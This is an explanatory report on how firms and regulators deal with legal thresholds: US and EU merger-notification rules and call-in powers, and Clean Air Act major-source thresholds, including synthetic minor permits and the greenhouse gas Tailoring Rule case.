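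The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares merger control with the Department of Justice, adjusts these thresholds every year in line with gross national product, the total income of a country's residents. The lowest was originally $50 million (FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act*), and the latest adjustment raised it by 5.93 percent from $126.4 million (Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026)). National product grows with output as well as prices, so the threshold rises faster than inflation when the economy expands. Over time, deals of the same real value fall below it.

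### What firms did when the threshold jumped

Until 2001, firms had to report many deals worth as little as $10 million to $15 million. Congress then raised the minimum to $50 million at a stroke. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used the change to find out what happens when the authorities stop hearing about a whole class of mergers. The study compares "newly exempt" deals, which firms had to report only before 2001, with deals large enough to require a report throughout. These are yearly averages from its *Online Appendix* (2018), leaving out 2001 itself:

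| | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exempt deals: notifications | 1,732 | 5 |
| Newly exempt deals: investigations | 160 | 12 |
| Newly exempt deals: mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Larger deals: notifications | 1,240 | 950 |
| Larger deals: investigations | 286 | 250 |
| Larger deals: mergers | 1,536 | 1,271 |

Total notifications fell by about two-thirds, and investigations of newly exempt deals fell by more than 90 percent. The number of newly exempt mergers also fell, because the late-1990s boom in mergers of every size ended. To separate the effect of the law from the effect of the boom ending, Wollmann split each group into horizontal mergers, in which buyer and target are in the same industry, and all others. Antitrust law mostly threatens horizontal mergers, so the firms involved in them had the most to gain from escaping regulators' notice.

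In a version of the test limited to deals under $150 million, newly exempt horizontal mergers (those between competitors) rose by about 20 percent relative to other newly exempt mergers. Among the larger deals, the ratio of horizontal to other mergers fell by less than 1 percent. An economic downturn or a change in dealmakers' preferences could explain this pattern only if it affected small horizontal mergers but not large ones or small mergers of other kinds. The main estimate is 324 additional horizontal mergers a year. Wollmann concludes that firms were proposing deals they would not have attempted if the authorities had been watching.

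There is strong evidence that firms responded, but Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, argued that the data cannot show whether the extra mergers did any harm. Wollmann counted two firms as competitors if they shared a four-digit industry code, and those codes are very broad. Two funeral homes in different states, for example, share a code even though they have no customers in common. Stapp cites research on 80 American cartel indictments from 1970 to 1980. In 52 of them, the coded industry was at least 100 times the apparent size of the market the cartel had affected. Blocked mergers were also too rare, at 13 a year before the change and 9 after it, to show whether the authorities stopped fewer harmful deals.

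Wollmann accepts that the findings don't by themselves support a lower threshold, because exemptions also free officials to work on other cases. Before 2001, fewer than one in twelve notifications of the smaller deals led to an investigation. The estimates of the sales involved are rougher still. One method gives about $50 billion over ten years. Another gives $60.6 billion, but it relies on an estimate of the extra deals' value whose standard error is more than four times the estimate.

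The 2019 study also had to leave out every deal without a published price. Wollmann found in a follow-up, *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, that these make up about 60 percent of US mergers. After 2001, horizontal mergers rose sharply in this group too, and undisclosed prices became more common. For some of these deals, Wollmann could work out the price from the buyer's accounts, which must show the total cash spent on acquisitions each year. If a company spent $60 million on two acquisitions and announced that one had cost $25 million, the other cost $35 million. Most of the prices recovered this way were between $10 million and $100 million, so the deals were substantial. Lawyers often warn clients that announcing a sensitive deal can attract the authorities' attention.

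### Dialysis clinics

The best evidence of harm comes from one industry, dialysis. Patients with kidney failure need treatment several times a week and use a clinic near home, so a market may consist of two clinics worth $3 million to $5 million each. If one buys the other, competition in the area ends, but the deal is far too small for the firms to have to report it. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* summarizes Wollmann's study of about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership from 1996 to 2017. Firms had to report around half of them.

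The FTC forced the buyer to sell clinics in up to 90 percent of the reported dialysis acquisitions that would have concentrated a local market most. It almost never did so when an acquisition was exempt from reporting, even if the deal created a monopoly. Medicare, the public insurer, sets most dialysis prices, so a clinic without rivals has little reason to raise its price but can let quality slip. After exempt acquisitions that greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rate fell from 86 to 84 percent, which means roughly one-seventh more deaths.

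Wollmann estimates that making every dialysis merger reportable would have brought $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the authorities $10 million. This excludes what firms would have spent on filing, but even if each of some 2,000 exempt acquisitions had cost $100,000 to report, the total would have been $200 million, about a tenth of the benefits. A more serious limit is that few other industries have such small markets, fixed prices and well-recorded outcomes. Some states, including California, Oregon, New York and Illinois, have taken a narrower approach and passed their own notice laws for healthcare deals.

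### Drug projects that buyers shut down

Wollmann did not look for bunching below the new threshold because dealmakers like round numbers, and a researcher would struggle to tell this habit from attempts to avoid notification. The data contain 293 deals at exactly $50 million, and no more than ten in any of the neighboring $100,000 intervals that Wollmann lists. US law also forbids firms to manipulate a deal's value to escape notification.

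Some firms seem to keep deals below the notification threshold deliberately. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) summarizes work by Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, who found about 40 percent more deals than expected just below the US thresholds. The terms of these deals tended to leave more room for negotiating a low stated price, which suggests that firms adjust the price they report rather than the size of the deal.

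Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, studied what buyers did with the firms they bought. They theorize that an established company may buy a rival's unfinished product to stop its development. Suppose a start-up needs $30 million to finish a drug that will earn $60 million, of which $45 million will come from customers of an older company's drug. The start-up gains $30 million by finishing. The older company would spend the same $30 million for only $15 million in new earnings, so it would drop the project if it owned it. But it would lose $45 million if the start-up succeeded, so it can offer $40 million for the project, which leaves both companies better off. Patients lose a drug and the lower prices that competition might have brought.

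The researchers followed more than 16,000 drug projects. After an acquisition, development was 23.4 percent less likely to continue if the buyer already had a drug for the same disease that worked in the same way. The gap was wider where the buyer faced little competition or its patent had many years left. From this, they estimated that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions were "killer" ones. Acquisitions of overlapping projects also clustered just below the HSR threshold, while other drug acquisitions did not. This contrast helps address the round-number problem, because a preference for round prices should affect both kinds of deal.

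The study can't identify the motive behind any one closure. Most drug projects fail, and a company with two similar ones may sensibly drop the weaker. The researchers tested several innocent explanations and found that they did not account for the pattern, which is about the most that such data can show. The cluster shows that buyers with overlapping drugs avoided review, but not that the FTC would have stopped them, since officials would have had to predict which unfinished drugs would work. The threshold test covers only deals with published prices, in an industry where every project is unusually well documented.

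### Firms worth billions with almost no sales

The American test mainly uses the price of the deal, while most European tests use turnover, a firm's yearly sales. Under the main EU test, a deal goes to the European Commission if the firms' combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU. Turnover comes from audited accounts, so firms can check in advance whether they must file. But it measures only current sales, and a buyer may be paying for a firm's potential to grow.

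Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014 showed that a very large deal can fall below the notification threshold. Facebook agreed to pay $19 billion for a messaging service with more than 400 million users and revenue of about $10 million the year before. The deal fell far below the EU thresholds. The Commission reviewed it only because it met the national tests in three member states, and Facebook preferred one EU review to three national ones. The Commission approved the deal.

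To reach such mergers, Germany and Austria added tests in 2017 based on the value of the transaction, set at €400 million in Germany and €200 million in Austria. The buyer and target must also meet some turnover conditions, and the target must have substantial activity in the country. Without that last condition, a large American firm with sales in Germany might have to file there when buying an expensive start-up that did no business there.

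Requiring the target to have substantial domestic operations also leaves a gap. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an American AI developer, and paid to license its technology. Germany's competition authority decided that this was a merger but that it had no power to review it, because Inflection had no substantial operations in Germany. A value test would have caught the WhatsApp deal, but it misses cheap deals in small markets, including all of the dialysis clinic acquisitions.

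### Illumina, Grail and the limits of Article 22

The alternative to a better threshold is a call-in power, which lets an authority review mergers that fall below the threshold. In 2021 the European Commission tried to create such a power from Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets member states refer mergers to the Commission. Its drafters mainly had in mind states with no merger law of their own. The Commission announced that it would also accept referrals from states with merger laws, for deals too small to fall under those laws.

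The first test was Illumina's purchase of Grail for about $7 billion. Illumina makes machines that read DNA. Grail needed such machines to develop a blood test for many kinds of cancer, and it had no sales in Europe. The Commission worried that Illumina would cut off Grail's competitors from its machines. France asked the Commission to take the case, and five other countries joined the request. Illumina closed the deal in August 2021 without waiting for the Commission's decision. The Commission prohibited the merger a year later. In 2023 it fined Illumina €432 million for closing early and ordered it to sell Grail.

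On September 3, 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had no right to examine the deal, because a member state cannot refer a merger that it has no power to review under its own law. The court stressed that thresholds exist partly so that firms can tell in advance which authority they must ask for permission. The Commission withdrew its decisions, including the fine. But Illumina had already spun off Grail that June, after setbacks in a separate case brought by the FTC.

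The judges pointed to other ways of closing the gap. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Court of Justice curbs EC’s ambition to review non-notifiable mergers*, one was to change the turnover thresholds in the EU regulation. Member states could also widen their own laws, which was quicker because it did not require all of them to agree.

### Nvidia, Run:ai and the spread of national powers

Since 2022 Italy's competition authority has been able to call in a deal below the notification threshold if it poses concrete risks to competition. It used this power on Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli firm whose software shares out work among AI chips, and then referred the deal to the European Commission, which accepted the referral on October 31, 2024 (Taylor Wessing, *The European Commission and Art 22 referrals*). Run:ai's revenue was negligible, although Nvidia was paying $700 million for it.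 That December the Commission concluded that the deal raised no competition concerns (EU Reporter).

Norton Rose Fulbright's *Nvidia/Run:ai referral* describes the case as a test of the limits of the Illumina judgment. The referral seems to meet the court's main objection, because Italy had power over this deal, whereas France had none over the Grail deal. Nvidia, which sued even though it had won approval, says the difference is superficial. In its application, summarized on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, it describes Italy's powers as loosely defined, discretionary and used after the fact. If a state can give itself jurisdiction over any deal it dislikes, firms can predict a review no better than Illumina could.

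A US technology lobby is supporting Nvidia in the case, and nine countries, including Italy, are supporting the Commission (Boyce and Crofts (2025), in *Nvidia gets backing from Chamber of Progress in EU court battle*). At the hearing in March 2026, judges of the General Court asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before Italian courts (Boyce (2026), in *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*). They may be considering a narrow ruling that treats the Italian call-in as settled, but judges' questions are a poor guide to their rulings. The court had not ruled by mid-June.

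Meanwhile, more EU countries have adopted call-in powers. White & Case's *EU top court delivers a blow to the European Commission’s approach* counted seven countries with these powers at the time of the Illumina ruling. *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says* (Boyce, 2026) reported nine by June 2026, with another 12 due to follow. The official, Geoffrey Gray of Ireland's competition authority, warned that if Nvidia wins its case against the Commission, several countries might review the same deal at different times. Such a ruling would stop referrals to the Commission but leave the national powers in place, so firms could face more uncertainty.

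### How much certainty does the extra coverage cost?

The Commission considered more than 100 deals below the thresholds in the three years of its Article 22 policy (Morrison Foerster's *Illumina Grail*) and took up only a few. Gray said that nearly every country with a call-in power except Italy had used it just once. Any given small deal is therefore very unlikely to be called in. But the uncertainty also burdens firms that are never called in, because they need lawyers to assess the risk and contract terms to settle who bears it. Nobody seems to have measured this burden. For a firm that is called in, the most visible burden is delay. Nvidia announced the Run:ai deal in April 2024 and closed it at the end of December, after a review that found nothing wrong.

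Legislators have tried to contain the uncertainty in several ways:

- **Time limits.** Italy can act until six months after a deal closes. Ireland has 60 working days from the moment the deal becomes public, closes or comes to the authority's attention, whichever is first.
- **A minimum size.** Denmark can call in a deal only if the firms have a combined Danish turnover of at least 50 million kroner (about €7 million). Italy requires the firms either to meet one of its two ordinary turnover tests or to have more than €5 billion in worldwide sales.
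- **A stated reason.** The Italian authority must point to concrete risks, which gives a court something to check.

A time limit probably helps most, because it gives a buyer a date after which it can safely combine the two businesses. The €5 billion criterion also helps, because most firms can tell at once that they are not at risk, while the largest buyers remain at risk however small the target.

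Ireland also raised its thresholds from July 1, 2026. It had received about 100 notifications in 2025, many of them for deals with little effect on competition, and Gray expected about half of the filings to disappear. Dozens of firms a year would avoid filing, in exchange for a small risk of being called in. This is why Gray calls the call-in power "pro-business", and the description seems fair for Ireland. Countries that add the power without raising their thresholds don't spare firms any filings.

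An authority can call in only the deals it knows about, and the American figures suggest that none of these safeguards addresses this weakness. US authorities have always been free to challenge a deal below the threshold, which gives them much of what a call-in power would. Yet their investigations of newly exempt deals fell from 160 a year to 12 once firms stopped reporting those deals. An authority will hear of Nvidia buying a start-up for $700 million, but probably not of one dialysis clinic buying another.

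Regulators can use a call-in power on deals of that kind only if they have a way to learn about them. Wollmann suggests a short, simple form for small mergers, which would cost firms little, with the full filing required only for the few that worry the authorities. The EU's Digital Markets Act already does something similar for the largest technology platforms, which must tell the Commission about planned acquisitions of digital businesses, whatever the size of the deal.

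## How do air-pollution permits treat a factory that could exceed the threshold but promises not to?

The US Clean Air Act bases its thresholds on what a plant could emit. A factory runs for decades and its emissions can rise from one year to the next, while a new factory has no past emissions to measure. A plant that could exceed a threshold may still avoid the stricter duties by accepting an enforceable limit that keeps its emissions below that threshold.

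### What a major source must do

A plant at or above the threshold is a "major source". The threshold varies by program, industry and local air quality. The table combines figures from *EPA Should Conduct More Oversight of Synthetic-Minor-Source Permitting*, a 2021 audit by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and from *Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources*, by the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

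| Program | Threshold (tons per year) | What a major source must do |
|---|---|---|
| Operating permits | 100 of an ordinary pollutant, or less in polluted areas; 10 of one hazardous pollutant or 25 of all hazardous pollutants combined | Hold a permit that lists all its Clean Air Act duties; monitor, keep records and report |
| New or expanded plants where the air meets national standards | 250 of an ordinary pollutant, or 100 in 28 listed industries | Use the best available control technology |
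| New or expanded plants where the air fails those standards | 100 of the pollutant concerned, or less if the air is worse | Achieve the lowest achievable emission rate |
| Hazardous pollutants | 10 of one, or 25 combined | Match the pollution control of the best-controlled plants in the industry |

Ordinary pollutants include nitrogen oxides and sulfur dioxide, while hazardous ones, such as benzene, can cause cancer or other serious illness. In the Los Angeles area, the operating-permit threshold for two ordinary pollutants is only 10 tons, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Did Not Ensure that Two of the Largest Air Oversight* (2024). Regulators count each ordinary pollutant separately, so they don't add 60 tons of nitrogen oxides to 60 tons of carbon monoxide. These thresholds suit ordinary pollutants much better than greenhouse gases, which facilities emit in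 far larger amounts.

### Potential to emit

A plant's potential to emit is the most it could release "under its physical and operational design", taking into account any enforceable limits on its operation. Consider a boiler that emits 30 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour. A year has 8,760 hours and a US ton has 2,000 pounds, so its potential is

30 × 8,760 / 2,000 = 131.4 tons per year

Where the threshold is 100 tons, the boiler is a major source even if its owner plans to run it for only 3,000 hours and emit 45 tons. But the owner can ask for a permit that limits the boiler to 6,000 hours a year. Its potential emissions are then 90 tons, so it counts as a "synthetic minor" source. A "true minor" source would stay below the threshold even at full capacity. Permits can also limit production or fuel, or require equipment that removes pollution.

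Regulators don't always assume that equipment runs all year. EPA staff told the auditors that an emergency generator should count as running for about 500 hours a year. If it emits 40 pounds an hour, its potential emissions are 10 tons a year, not the 175 tons it would emit by running nonstop.

A factory that could exceed the threshold can be treated as a "synthetic minor source" if it accepts a binding limit on its emissions in return for lighter duties. French employers, by contrast, can stay below 50 employees simply by declaring a lower number. EPA's database listed 27,498 synthetic minor sources in 2019, more than twice the 12,282 major sources. The true number was probably higher, because the database listed none in Texas.

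The number of permits doesn't show how much pollution these limits prevent. A limit of 6,000 hours prevents none if the owner planned to run the boiler for only 3,000. If the owner wanted to run it for 7,000 hours, the limit cuts 1,000 hours of operation and prevents 15 tons of pollution.

### What makes the limit credible

Under EPA's guidance, limits should be enforceable in practice, meaning that an inspector can readily tell whether the plant is complying. The permit should specify a technically accurate limit, the equipment it covers, the period over which it applies, and a method of checking compliance.

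EPA wants annual limits to cover any 12 consecutive months, because an owner could get around a calendar-year limit. If the boiler's limit of 6,000 hours applied to calendar years, the owner could run it nonstop from July to the following June. It would run for about 4,400 hours in each calendar year and comply in both, yet emit 131 tons in 12 months. Under a rolling 12-month limit, the owner would be in violation by the end of March.

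A permit that only requires a plant to emit less than 249 tons is also hard to enforce, because an inspector can't see a yearly total. A federal court rejected such blanket limits in a 1988 case against the wood-products company Louisiana-Pacific. The limits remained common in the wood-pellet industry, where the nonprofit Environmental Integrity Project examined 21 plants in 2018. According to the inspector general's 2021 audit, seven had exceeded their permit limits, and four more had permits that lacked necessary pollution controls. Many units emitted much more than states and the industry had expected.

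The audit itself covered 16 natural gas sites in Colorado and Oklahoma, with 30 permits and 523 limits between them. It found that 23 of the permits did not fully follow EPA's guidance:

- 96 limits lacked the documents needed to check whether they were accurate.
- 55 lacked enough monitoring to show that pollution controls worked as well as assumed.
- 26, all in Oklahoma, had no stated method for checking compliance.
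- 25 applied over a period that did not follow the guidance.

Monitoring is crucial when a plant relies on control equipment to stay below the threshold. One site would have emitted 1,127 tons a year of volatile organic compounds, which help form smog, if it had run all year without controls. Its permit was based on a combustion device destroying 95 percent of them, which would leave 56 tons. If the device destroyed only 90 percent, the site would emit 113 tons and be a major source. At 60 percent, the level EPA researchers measured at one of eight sites in a 2014 study, it would emit 451 tons. Most of the permits that relied on such devices required periodic checks that the pilot light was burning and that there was no visible smoke, but neither check shows how much gas the device destroys.

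These findings show that the permits were weak, but they don't establish how many sites exceeded the threshold. Colorado officials said that operators' field tests showed 95 percent destruction most of the time, and both states had inspected all 16 sites on schedule. The auditors chose states with many synthetic minor gas sites and sampled only sites permitted at 80 percent or more of the threshold, so the results may not apply elsewhere. Better monitoring can be difficult because many gas sites are remote and have no electricity to run the instruments.

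### Who must be able to enforce it?

Until the mid-1990s, EPA generally counted only "federally enforceable" limits when calculating a factory's potential to emit, meaning limits that EPA and private citizens could enforce in federal court. Companies objected that an effective state limit reduces pollution just as well. In *National Mining Association v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that EPA had not justified ignoring effective state limits. The Clean Air Act defines a major source of hazardous pollutants by its potential to emit "considering controls", without restricting these to federal controls.

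The court told EPA to reconsider its rule for hazardous pollutants. In two more cases, in 1995 and 1996, it struck down the same requirement for construction and operating permits. EPA then adopted an interim policy of accepting limits that only a state or local agency could enforce, as long as they were enforceable in practice.

That policy relies on states to check the limits they write. EPA expects them to inspect a synthetic minor source at least once every five years if its permit allows emissions at 80 percent or more of the threshold. In a 2024 audit, the EPA Office of Inspector General identified 18 plants in Texas that appeared to be in this group and found that the state had not visited 11 of them between 2017 and 2022. The agency for the Los Angeles area had not visited 27 of its 109 such plants between 2016 and 2021.

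Texas replied that no law required it to identify such plants, and the Los Angeles agency denied that its 109 plants belonged in the group. The inspection schedule is only guidance, so EPA could not order them to follow it. Federal oversight was also weak. EPA's regional office for California had not collected the Los Angeles agency's inspection plans for 14 years. EPA's right to enforce a limit does little good if the agency doesn't know which plants to check.

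Neighbors can also question a doubtful assumption before the plant is built, because EPA's rules require a 30-day public comment period before a state approves the construction of a minor source. Oklahoma did not offer a comment period for individual synthetic minor permits until it changed its rules in 2021, and EPA staff suspected that other states also lacked one.

In July 2026 EPA proposed to drop the federal requirement for public comment on minor-source permits and let states decide whether to invite it. EPA's *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements* (2026) argues that the Clean Air Act requires public participation for major sources but not for minor ones. The agency's press release (EPA, 2026) adds that minor sources generally emit little and that unnecessary comment periods slow construction.

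This is a reasonable argument for true minor sources, but the proposal would apply equally to synthetic ones. A plant that could emit 1,127 tons without controls counts as minor only because its permit was written on the assumption that the controls work, and the comment period lets outsiders test that assumption. The proposal would not affect major-source permits or a separate type of state operating permit that is federally enforceable. States would have to consult the public and get EPA's approval before dropping comment periods.

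### Adding up equipment under common control

The Clean Air Act prevents a company from staying below a threshold for hazardous pollutants by treating each piece of equipment as a separate plant. It adds together all sources "within a contiguous area and under common control", a definition quoted in Illinois Lawyer Now's *EPA Returns to Prior Approach to Major Source Reclassification*. Three paint lines that each emit 9 tons of the same hazardous pollutant are one 27-ton source if one company runs them on the same site. In the *National Mining Association* case, the court upheld EPA's decision to add up all hazardous emissions at a site, even from different kinds of industrial activity.

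For ordinary pollutants, EPA combines equipment only if it is under common control, in the same broad industrial category, and on contiguous or adjacent land. In *Summit Petroleum v. EPA* (2012), a federal appeals court rejected EPA's attempt to combine a Michigan gas plant with about 100 wells that supplied it, some miles away. EPA had called them adjacent because they worked together, but the court held that "adjacent" refers to physical distance. Since 2016, EPA has generally combined oil and gas sites that share equipment and are within a quarter of a mile of each other.

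Common control can also be hard to judge. If a landfill sells its gas to a separate company next door, each business depends on the other, but neither owns the other. In a 2018 letter about such a case, EPA defined control as the power to dictate decisions that affect compliance with air-pollution rules. This definition helps businesses predict how EPA will treat them, but two closely linked plants can each have their own threshold as a result.

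EPA's "project emissions accounting" rule lets an existing plant subtract planned emission cuts when it expands. A project at a major source normally needs a major-source permit if it adds 40 tons or more of nitrogen oxides a year. Under the rule, a company that adds 60 tons but plans to cut 25 elsewhere as part of the same project can count the increase as 35. Bloomberg Government's *Court Probes Accountability in EPA Air Pollution Accounting Rule* (2026) reported that a D.C. Circuit judge asked how closely such cuts must be related to the new development. The court upheld the policy in July 2026 but left room for case-by-case challenges (Guillén, *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy*, 2026).

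### Once in, always in

The longest dispute about these thresholds is over whether a major source of hazardous pollutants can ever leave that category. In 1995 EPA adopted a policy known as "once in, always in". A plant could avoid the strict technology standard by accepting a limit, but only before its first compliance date. A plant that missed that date had to meet the standard permanently, however little it emitted. EPA wanted plants to keep the reductions the standard had achieved.

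EPA withdrew the policy in January 2018 because the Act's definition of a major source sets no such deadline. A 2020 rule confirmed that a plant could at any time become an "area source", the Act's term for a smaller source of hazardous pollutants, by reducing its potential to emit below the 10- and 25-ton thresholds.

Environmental groups and several states sued. Opponents argue that the change lets clean plants become dirtier. Suppose a plant would emit 40 tons of hazardous pollutants without controls, and the standard cuts this to 4. If the plant can leave the major-source category, it could accept a limit of 24 tons, run its controls less often, and emit six times as much as before while staying below the threshold.

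EPA's *Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources Under Section 112* argues instead that the chance of lighter duties encourages plants to find new ways to reduce pollution. A plant that still emits 28 tons under the standard could switch to a cleaner paint and emit 24. Under "once in, always in", switching would not have freed the plant from the standard, so it had less reason to do so. *Final Rulemaking to Address Reclassification of HAP Major Sources as Area Sources*, by the consultancy ALL4, describes a client that significantly reduced its emissions and escaped three major-source standards. This is one case from a firm that sells such advice, but it shows that the incentive can work.

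Both effects are plausible, and the net effect depends on how many plants of each kind there are. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program points out that the standards often bring emissions below the thresholds. Many plants therefore probably have room to pollute more. Not all of them will, because a plant that has already bought its control equipment saves only the cost of running it, and other rules may still require it to use that equipment.

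EPA projected that the 2020 rule would increase hazardous emissions by 919 to 1,258 tons a year, about what 37 to 50 plants would emit at 25 tons each. It also estimated savings of $90 million a year, or very roughly $70,000 to $100,000 for each additional ton. Whether the savings justify the emissions depends on the pollutant, because a ton of mercury does far more harm than a ton of methanol.

None of these figures measures what plants emitted after leaving the category. EPA reviewed the permits of 69 plants that had left, but permits show only what a plant is allowed to emit. A better test would compare measured emissions at the same plants before and after they left.

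In 2023 EPA proposed a compromise under which plants could still become area sources but would have to keep their existing controls or equivalent ones. The final rule of September 2024 was much narrower. It applied to plants subject to standards that EPA had used to meet its legal duties on seven pollutants that persist in the environment and build up in living things, such as mercury. Those plants had to keep meeting the standards even after becoming area sources. EPA left the broader safeguards for later, according to its fact sheet, EPA (2024).

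Congress repealed the 2024 rule under the Congressional Review Act, with a resolution that President Trump signed on June 20, 2025. The Act also bars EPA from issuing a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorizes one. On January 2, 2026, EPA published a rule restoring the 2020 text. EPA's *Congressional Review Act Revocation of 2024 Review of Final Rule Reclassification* (2025) estimates that the repeal saves $65.5 million a year.

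The lawsuits against the 2020 rule were still pending in February 2026. That rule had also removed the federal enforceability requirement from EPA's definition of potential to emit for hazardous pollutants, 25 years after the *National Mining Association* ruling. The D.C. Circuit separated the challenge to that change into its own case and put it on hold.

In a separate case filed in August 2025, the Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged a 2015 rule in which EPA had declared that existing standards fulfilled its duties on the seven persistent pollutants. The deadline for such a challenge had long passed, but the group argues that the repeal created new grounds for one. That case is also on hold until the court decides one of the main challenges to the 2020 rule.

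## What happens when a threshold is applied to something it was not written for?

Congress chose the Clean Air Act's thresholds of 100 and 250 tons a year mainly for pollutants such as soot and sulfur dioxide. Plants that can emit that much of either are usually large industrial ones. But the thresholds apply to "any air pollutant", and in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court ruled that the Act's definition of an air pollutant includes greenhouse gases. Furnaces and boilers emit far more carbon dioxide than soot or sulfur, so the same thresholds would have covered schools, offices and apartment buildings. EPA responded by setting higher thresholds for greenhouse gases, but the Supreme Court struck them down.

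### Why 100 tons of carbon dioxide is so little

For every million British thermal units (Btu) of natural gas it burns, a boiler without special controls emits roughly 0.1 pounds of nitrogen oxides and 117 pounds of carbon dioxide. With 8,760 hours in a year, its potential to emit reaches 100 tons at a capacity of

100 × 2,000 / (pounds per million Btu × 8,760)

For nitrogen oxides, that is about 228 million Btu an hour, the size of a large factory's boiler. For carbon dioxide, it is about 0.2 million Btu an hour, the size of two large home furnaces.

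These buildings came under the thresholds because of a rule about cars. In its 2009 "endangerment finding", EPA concluded that greenhouse gases from new vehicles contribute to climate change and so endanger public health and welfare. It then set emission standards for cars and trucks, which took effect on January 2, 2011. EPA had long applied the permit thresholds to every pollutant it regulated under any part of the Act, so once the vehicle standards took effect, the thresholds automatically applied to greenhouse gases from buildings and factories too.

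The Supreme Court's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014), the ruling that later settled the matter, reports what EPA expected to happen:

| | Existing program | With greenhouse gases at 100 or 250 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to build or expand, per year | About 800 | Nearly 82,000 |
| Administrative cost of these, per year | $12 million | Over $1.5 billion |
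| Sources needing operating permits | Fewer than 15,000 | About 6.1 million |
| Administrative cost of these, per year | $62 million | $21 billion |

The cost of administering each operating permit would have stayed at around $4,000 or a little less, so the increase would have come almost entirely from the number of sources. EPA also expected the new sources to spend $147 billion to get permits, or about $24,000 each. Operating permits generally don't require new pollution cuts, so a school could have paid that much without emitting any less.

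EPA used these consequences to justify its rule, so it had a reason to stress them. But even if the figure of 6.1 million sources was ten times too high, there would still have been 40 times as many as before. Many buildings could have stayed below the threshold if their owners had accepted limits on running hours, as owners of synthetic minor sources do, but officials would have had to write and check those limits too.

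### EPA's substitute thresholds

EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration and Title V Greenhouse Gas Tailoring Rule* (2010) replaced the statutory thresholds with much higher ones for greenhouse gases. EPA argued that Congress had designed the permits for a fairly small number of large industrial plants. It refused to exempt greenhouse gases entirely, because it believed the Clean Air Act clearly covered them. It planned to start with the largest sources and then lower the thresholds as close to the statutory levels as it could.

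The rule counted six gases together in tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, which weights each gas by how much warming it causes.

| Phase | Sources covered |
|---|---|
| January to June 2011 | Only plants that needed a permit anyway because of other pollutants; they had to control greenhouse gases if these came to at least 75,000 tons a year |
| From July 2011 | Also plants that could emit at least 100,000 tons, including when they expanded in a way that added at least 75,000 tons |
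| From July 2013 | Possibly smaller plants, but none below 50,000 tons |
| By April 2016 | A further decision on small sources, which might exempt some permanently |

In 2012 EPA decided to keep the thresholds where they were. It had already narrowed its approval of permit programs in 24 states, because they still applied the old thresholds to greenhouse gases.

A gas boiler that can emit 100 tons of nitrogen oxides can also emit about 117,000 tons of carbon dioxide, so EPA's new threshold of 100,000 tons of carbon dioxide covers gas boilers of about the same size as the old 100-ton threshold did for nitrogen oxides. The thousandfold increase was therefore less arbitrary than it sounds, though the match is looser for other fuels.

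### Why the Supreme Court rejected them

Companies and several states sued. A federal appeals court dismissed their challenge to the Tailoring Rule because the rule only relaxed existing requirements and so didn't harm them. But on June 23, 2014, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that EPA could not require a plant to get a permit because of its greenhouse gas emissions alone.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, first concluded that the Act had not forced EPA to count greenhouse gases, because "any air pollutant" can mean different things in different parts of the Act. EPA had read the phrase narrowly for decades. In a provision about visibility, for example, it took "any pollutant" to mean only pollutants that reduce visibility. If the phrase covered everything that enters the air, a plant would need a permit for emitting steam.

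The Court next considered whether EPA could choose to count greenhouse gases anyway. It used EPA's own projections to show that this would make the permit programs unworkable, and it said that Congress must speak clearly if it wants to give an agency power over a large part of the economy.

EPA argued that its higher thresholds solved the problem. The Court replied that agencies may interpret unclear terms, but that a term could hardly be clearer than a precise number. It saw the fact that EPA could make its interpretation work only by changing the number as a sign that the interpretation was wrong.

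The Court also distinguished the Tailoring Rule from a decision not to enforce the law. An agency with too few staff can choose which violators to pursue. But under the Tailoring Rule, a plant emitting 90,000 tons of greenhouse gases without a permit was not violating the law. EPA could not have protected schools just by promising not to pursue them, because private citizens can also sue to enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $37,500 a day at the time.

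### What the Court let stand

Seven justices agreed that EPA could require the best available control technology for greenhouse gases at plants that needed a construction permit anyway because of other pollutants. The Act requires such technology for "each pollutant subject to regulation", which is clearer than "any air pollutant", and applying this to greenhouse gases only added a duty for plants that already needed permits.

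The government told the Court that these plants produced about 83 percent of greenhouse gas emissions from US stationary sources (factories, power plants and buildings). The additional plants EPA wanted to cover produced only 3 percent. That leaves at most 14 percent for all the smaller sources, including the millions the statutory thresholds would have brought in.

EPA therefore lost little coverage, but the 83 percent overstates how much it could achieve with these permits. An owner needs a permit only to build or modify a plant, and in the first years most of the required controls were energy efficiency improvements.

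### Two dissents

Four of the Supreme Court's nine justices would have let EPA require permits from large emitters of greenhouse gases. Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote for them, agreed that applying the 250-ton threshold literally to greenhouse gases would be absurd. The Act requires permits for "any" source that can emit 250 tons of "any" air pollutant, and Breyer pointed out that a court could read an exception into either "any". He would have excluded small sources instead of excluding greenhouse gases, as the majority did.

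Breyer's exception fits the threshold's purpose better than the majority's reading does. A 1977 Senate report said the permits made sense for new power plants and steel mills but could be unreasonable for a new heating plant at a junior college. Under the majority's reading, a plant that emits a million tons of carbon dioxide but little else needs no permit.

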